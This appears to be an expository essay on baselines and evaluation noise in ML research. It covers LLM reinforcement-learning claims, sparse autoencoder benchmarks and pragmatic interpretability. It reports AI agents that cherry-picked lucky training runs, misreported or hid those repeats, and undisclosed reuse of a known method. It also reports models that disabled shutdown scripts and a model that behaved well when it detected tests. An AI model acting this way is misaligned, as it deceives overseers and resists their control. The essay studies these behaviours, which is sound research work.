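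Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven such papers and found that most had understated the model's score before training. *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of about 49%, but a standardised evaluation gave 64.3%. Compared with that higher score, random rewards added about 6 points. Chandak and colleagues suspect that much of the training only taught models to present answers in the expected format, which a better prompt or a few worked examples would achieve without training.

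The scores before and after training come from different evaluations, which weakens the comparison. An evaluation that adds 15 points to the untrained model's score might add 15 to the trained model's as well, leaving the gain intact. Until someone runs both models through the same evaluation, the comparison shows only that the papers didn't establish their gains, not that the gains were false.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did run such a comparison, for a different group of models. They gave each model suitable settings and averaged ten runs on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. These are some of the models that other groups had trained from the same small starting model:

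| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. FastCuRL's gain was mostly on the 2024 problems, which suggests overfitting to a familiar test.

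Noise can produce gains of this size. A language model's output is partly random, so its score changes from run to run, and one extra correct answer on AIME is worth 3.3 points. The starting model's scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. With that much variation, a second run of the same model would beat the first by at least seven points about 15% of the time. Averaging ten runs reduces this noise. Open-RS3's gain of 1.0 point then has a standard error of about 2.1, so it is indistinguishable from zero, while DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is more than three times its standard error.

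### Research done by AI agents

An AI agent can run many experiments, which gives it many chances to mistake noise for progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of SDPO, a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

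Under a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents had reported better results than these. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. With the AIME noise described above, picking the best of ten runs of an unchanged model would add about seven points on average. A strong baseline doesn't prevent this inflation unless it gets the same number of attempts. Rerunning the chosen method with new seeds would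 also expose most of the luck.

Newer models had a different advantage, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. In a test of invention, this counts as data leakage, although Astra still didn't match the original result.

### Why a strong baseline is still needed

One can fairly object that beating a dumb baseline proves little. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B, which was made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. It scored 79.4% on MATH-500, up from 64.3% for the original model, a gain far larger than the noise. But Qwen's developers had already released an instruction-tuned version of the original model that scores 82.9%, so anyone who wanted a better score on that benchmark could have downloaded that version instead.

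The untrained model is the minimum a method should beat, and the instruction-tuned model is a strong baseline. Failing to beat the untrained model on a test with a working positive control is strong evidence against a method, but a method that beats it still has to be compared with the strong baseline. In gene perturbation, the strong baseline now performs much better than the training average. Panagopoulos and colleagues compared eight methods on six datasets and got the best overall results from a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It used a public database of what genes do and beat both the deep networks and the linear models.

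The dumb baseline is still worth running first because it takes little time and leaves little room for error. A strong baseline, by contrast, needs tuning, and a researcher who hopes to beat it has a reason to stop tuning early. Choosing a simple method that suits the question also helps. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, a 2026 review, recommends the additive baseline for combinations of genes, predicting the training average or no change when effects are small, and a regularised linear model to test whether a nonlinear network adds anything.

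### How far re-evaluations generalise

People who re-evaluate a complex method can also tune unfairly, because they have less reason to get the best out of it. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used default settings and limited adaptation of each network to three days. To guard against mistakes, they asked the networks' developers to review their code. One team sent a correction that made its own model do worse, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported the original result.

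These studies don't give a failure rate for machine learning as a whole, because people tend to re-evaluate papers that look doubtful or have attracted a lot of attention. Chandak and colleagues, for example, chose seven papers that had been popular on social media, several of them with startling claims. Hochlehnert and colleagues do list other fields in which well-tuned simple baselines outperformed months of published progress, including continual learning, where a model must learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones.

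Re-evaluating only suspicious papers can overstate how often a field's reported gains are illusory. Suppose that 10 of a field's 100 papers report illusory gains, and that 8 of those 10 look suspicious, along with 9 of the 90 sound papers. If someone re-evaluates all 17 suspicious papers, 8 of them, or 47%, will fail, although the rate in the field is 10%. Estimating the field's rate requires a random sample of all its papers, including those that don't look suspicious.

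## Simple and random baselines in interpretability and alignment research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a language model, called activations, mean. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, represents each token as 2,304 activations at each of its 26 layers. Researchers can't check their interpretations the way a biologist can check a prediction about a gene, by repeating the experiment and measuring the effect.

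Many of them assume that a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of the 2,304 numbers. The simplest way to find the direction is a difference of means, which takes the average activations on texts about the bridge and subtracts the average on other texts. Another way is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that uses activations to distinguish the two kinds of text. Researchers can then detect the concept by checking how far new activations point in that direction. They can also try steering, or adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, in the hope that the model will mention the bridge.

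Both methods need labelled texts for every concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a small network that rewrites the activations *x* as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>3</sub>*d*<sub>3</sub> + …

Each *d* is a direction, and each *z* is the strength of that direction in the current token. The network's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder stores the directions. Training makes the sum as close to *x* as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. A dictionary for Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 entries, with 160 active at a time. Another language model then reads the texts that activate an entry and writes a label for it.

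Researchers hope that each entry in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary is a concept the model really uses, but nobody has a list of those concepts to compare the dictionary with. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains that researchers therefore judge SAEs by indirect measures. A score on an indirect measure means little until it is compared with the score of a much simpler method, or of one that can't have found any concepts.

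### Comparing SAEs with prompts and word counts

The best-known comparison is AxBench, a Stanford benchmark. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested about a dozen methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer and 144 labelled training texts per concept. They took the concepts from the SAEs' own labels, so in principle every concept had a matching dictionary entry.

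Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random text that contains the concept than to a random text that doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed its answers toward the concept. A language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

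| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, entry chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | – | 0.615 |

The SAE-steered answers averaged 0.165. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so at least 83% of them scored zero on at least one of the three counts. The prompting baseline they trailed just put an instruction to include the concept before the request.

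A classifier that counts words, without looking at the model's activations, got an AUROC of 0.914 on the detection test, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a method has found anything inside the model. Wu and colleagues say that word counting exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. Their design introduces an obvious one, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the texts that contained the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary texts that didn't. A detector could therefore do fairly well by recognising which model wrote each text.

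The two SAE rows differ in how the dictionary entry was chosen. Choosing the entry that best separated the training texts, instead of relying on the labels, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary usually contained a useful entry, but the label pointed to the wrong one. The entries that were better at detection were no better at steering, however. Similarly, the linear probe had nearly the best detection score but a worse steering score than the SAEs. An entry can be active whenever a concept appears without having much influence on what the model writes.

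### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also attribute much of the steering result to the labels. They labelled SAE entries with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They labelled an entry "baseball" if it was active on many of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active on other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, filtered out entries that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each site.

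With these labels, steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several sites. It still fell short of prompting, which Jørgensen and Hansen say "can seem unfair" as a baseline because the model was trained to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable when testing whether SAEs have found directions that influence the model, but prompting is the right baseline for someone who just wants the model to mention baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen concede this, calling steering "controlled damage" to the model.

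The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because the LoRA score came from AxBench, which used different concepts, and LoRA wasn't run on the new ones. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a label like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of the old ones, so LoRA might have improved too. A similar problem arose with language models whose scores before and after training came from different evaluations.

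They also chose the entries before the concepts. AxBench starts with a concept and requires an entry that steers towards it, whereas this procedure searches for the entries with the clearest labels. It shows that some SAE entries steer well, which was not visible in the AxBench average, but not that a researcher who needs a particular concept will find an entry for it. Still, removing the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference, so the better labels seem to account for most of the improvement.

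### Replacing learned parts with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs need to learn their directions at all by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values. These SAEs serve as random controls. If a score proves that an SAE has learned meaningful directions, an SAE with random directions should score much lower.

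The random baseline has three versions. In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can turn only slightly. In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which activations switch each entry on, and training adjusts only the threshold and the directions.

The paper's summary compares trained SAEs with controls on three tests:

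- **Interpretability, 0.90 against 0.87.** A language model writes a label for an entry, and another uses the label to predict which texts activate it. The abstract doesn't name the control behind the 0.87, but the soft-frozen decoder got 0.88.
- **Probing, 0.72 against 0.69.** The researchers pick the single entry that best indicates a concept and measure how accurately it classifies texts. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder.
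- **Causal editing, 0.72 against 0.73.** The researchers copy some of the SAE's values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The 0.73 belongs to the soft-frozen decoder.

So the summary takes the best control for each test, and no single control matches the trained SAE on everything. These are the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

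| Test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two models and several settings, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The controls therefore don't generally match the trained SAEs, though many of the gaps are surprisingly small.

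### What the random controls leave to training

The controls are also only partly random. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when an entry is active, which is determined by the encoder, and both decoder controls have fully trained encoders. A good score from them shows that these two tests measure little about the decoder's directions, not that an SAE could do without learning. The frozen encoder is a more relevant control for that question, and it does clearly worse, with only about 30% of its entries scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. Its probing score of 0.64, where guessing gets 0.50, is still a useful warning, because with 73,728 random entries to choose from, one will separate the texts fairly well by luck.

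The soft-frozen decoder can learn more than its constraint suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so each can turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within that range of any starting direction is below 10<sup>−315</sup>. But a direction can be useful without matching the concept exactly. If *d* is the random start and *c* is a concept at right angles to it, the direction 0.8*d* + 0.6*c* is within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can bring a direction much closer to a concept than chance would.

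Tightening the limit on how far the directions can turn tests this explanation. The editing score is 0.71 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.68 at 0.95, which allows a turn of 18 degrees. It drops to about 0.56 when the directions can't turn at all. Most of the improvement in editing seems to require only a small turn, so the soft-frozen result is poor evidence that random directions are enough.

The editing score of 0.56 should be compared with the score for an edit that does nothing, which is about 0.5. The score averages two things, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, and doing nothing gets about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. On another model, Llama-3-8B, a failed control that reconstructed none of the variance in the activations scored 0.485, while the trained SAEs scored about 0.53. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and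 0.51. Ties in those two places provide almost no evidence about SAEs, because the test barely separates any of them from doing nothing.

A narrower criticism is still serious. People have treated these scores as evidence that SAEs find the model's own concepts, and the scores can't support that conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a critique of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others, so they could check how many the SAEs recovered. Four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them frequently active ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

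### Testing the tests

A tie with a random control may mean only that the test is weak, as with the gene data. Chanin examined the tests directly using SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE measures.

When the same SAE was scored five times with different random seeds, its single-entry probing scores varied enough that two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to mean much. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, and it wasn't significant even though Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. On causal editing, re-scoring the same SAE gave a threshold of only 0.004. But in the random-control experiment, editing scores varied much more across the three runs, with standard deviations of about 0.05 for the trained SAE and 0.04 for the soft-frozen decoder, so the tie could hide a real difference.

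Chanin also used artificial activations with known directions, so a perfect dictionary built from those directions could serve as a positive control. The perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off dictionary entries can remove the bias from a deliberately biased classifier. On another measure, targeted probe perturbation, some SAEs scored lower the longer they trained. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

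Probing did much better, and its scores generally rose with the true quality of the dictionary. The most reliable version uses 113 datasets instead of five. But even that version did not reliably distinguish SAEs of the same design with slightly different settings, which is the comparison SAE developers usually need to make. On several measures, the best of the same four variants was different for each of three training seeds.

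### Trying the simplest method first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew practical advice from this experience. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, improving how well they reconstructed activations, and later felt it had learned little from the first months. It learned more by trying SAEs on concrete tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on SAE entries to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

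The team now recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing first, and adding complexity only when these fail. One of its reasons, which Karpathy also gives, is that every extra component is another place for bugs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, the team's leader, says SAEs do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers know which concept they want, but are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. AxBench tests only known concepts, so it can't measure that use.

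The team's main example is a model that seemed to resist being shut down. While solving a series of math problems on a computer, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and models in this test sometimes did so even when told "please let us shut you down". This could be a sign of self-preservation, which would be alarming.

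The researchers read Gemini's reasoning instead of examining its activations. The model appeared to be confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. If so, telling it which instruction took priority should end the resistance. They added a statement that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and Gemini complied every time.

This is a good test because the explanation predicted the result. A very forceful instruction might suppress resistance whatever its cause. The earlier polite request is some evidence against that reading, because it asked for compliance without saying which instruction took priority, and it didn't always work. The explanation may not extend to other models. Google DeepMind notes that the research group Palisade found some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt.

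The second example needed access to activations, though not an SAE. By Google DeepMind's account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in activations between a prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting real use. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Despite years of work on SAEs, they did no better.

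The subtracted direction might contain something besides awareness of being tested, and removing it might cause bad behaviour that the model would never show in real use. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but thinks it unlikely. A natural check is to subtract random, unrelated directions of the same length and see whether the rate of bad behaviour rises as much.

Outside interpretability, Ethan Perez gives similar advice in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). To get a language model to do something new, he starts by sending 10 to 100 messages in an ordinary chat window. If that isn't enough, he tries, in order, adding worked examples to the prompt, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and fine-tuning the model. Reinforcement learning is "generally a last resort", because it is slow and needs complicated code. Sampling many answers and keeping the best often works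 just as well, and it shows what highly rewarded answers look like, which can reveal a faulty reward before anyone trains on it.

Perez cares more about speed than Karpathy does. He wants experiments to finish overnight and suggests cutting test sets to 1,000 or even 300 examples. Test sets that small can show whether an idea works at all. But with 300 examples and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a small gain over a baseline from noise. A chat window produces no score, so it isn't an end-to-end skeleton. When he gets to fine-tuning, Perez does include a dumb baseline by requiring the test loss to fall below that of guessing.

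### When simple baselines are a poor guide

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 work, puts less weight on measurable tasks. Google DeepMind describes his team as picking an interesting question and trying many approaches until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that.

The researchers began the Sonnet project curious about what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. If they had searched for whichever direction produced the most misbehaviour, they could easily have found one that caused misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead to blackmail, one of the behaviours being tested, so the researchers had to explore further before they understood the effect. In another project, the team spent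 a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before it had anything to test.

Google DeepMind accepts that this works for Lindsey's team, which gets early access to new models and has unusually good judgement about what to pursue. It advises exploring for about two weeks and then looking for a task that would confirm the finding. Both approaches end with a test that the idea could fail, but they differ over how long a researcher should explore before running one.

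In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, argues for trying to understand neural networks completely, even when simpler methods are more useful now. He compares those methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to be very different from today's models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

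Gao agrees that research needs measurable progress, and believes this kind has it. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it trained its models specially to be easy to interpret, so the comparison with 2022 is less direct. On the strictest measures Gao can think of, every existing technique scores exactly zero.

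A reply to Gao's post objects that a large model contains too much detail for any person to understand fully, and that hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate an explanation. If that is right, every technique may keep scoring zero on the strict measure. Baselines can't settle the matter, because a technique's loss to a prompt shows which one to use today, while Gao is betting on what understanding will make possible later. But baselines can test whether the work is progressing. If researchers switch to a weaker measure because every technique scores zero on the strict one, they should first find out how a random control scores on the weaker measure.
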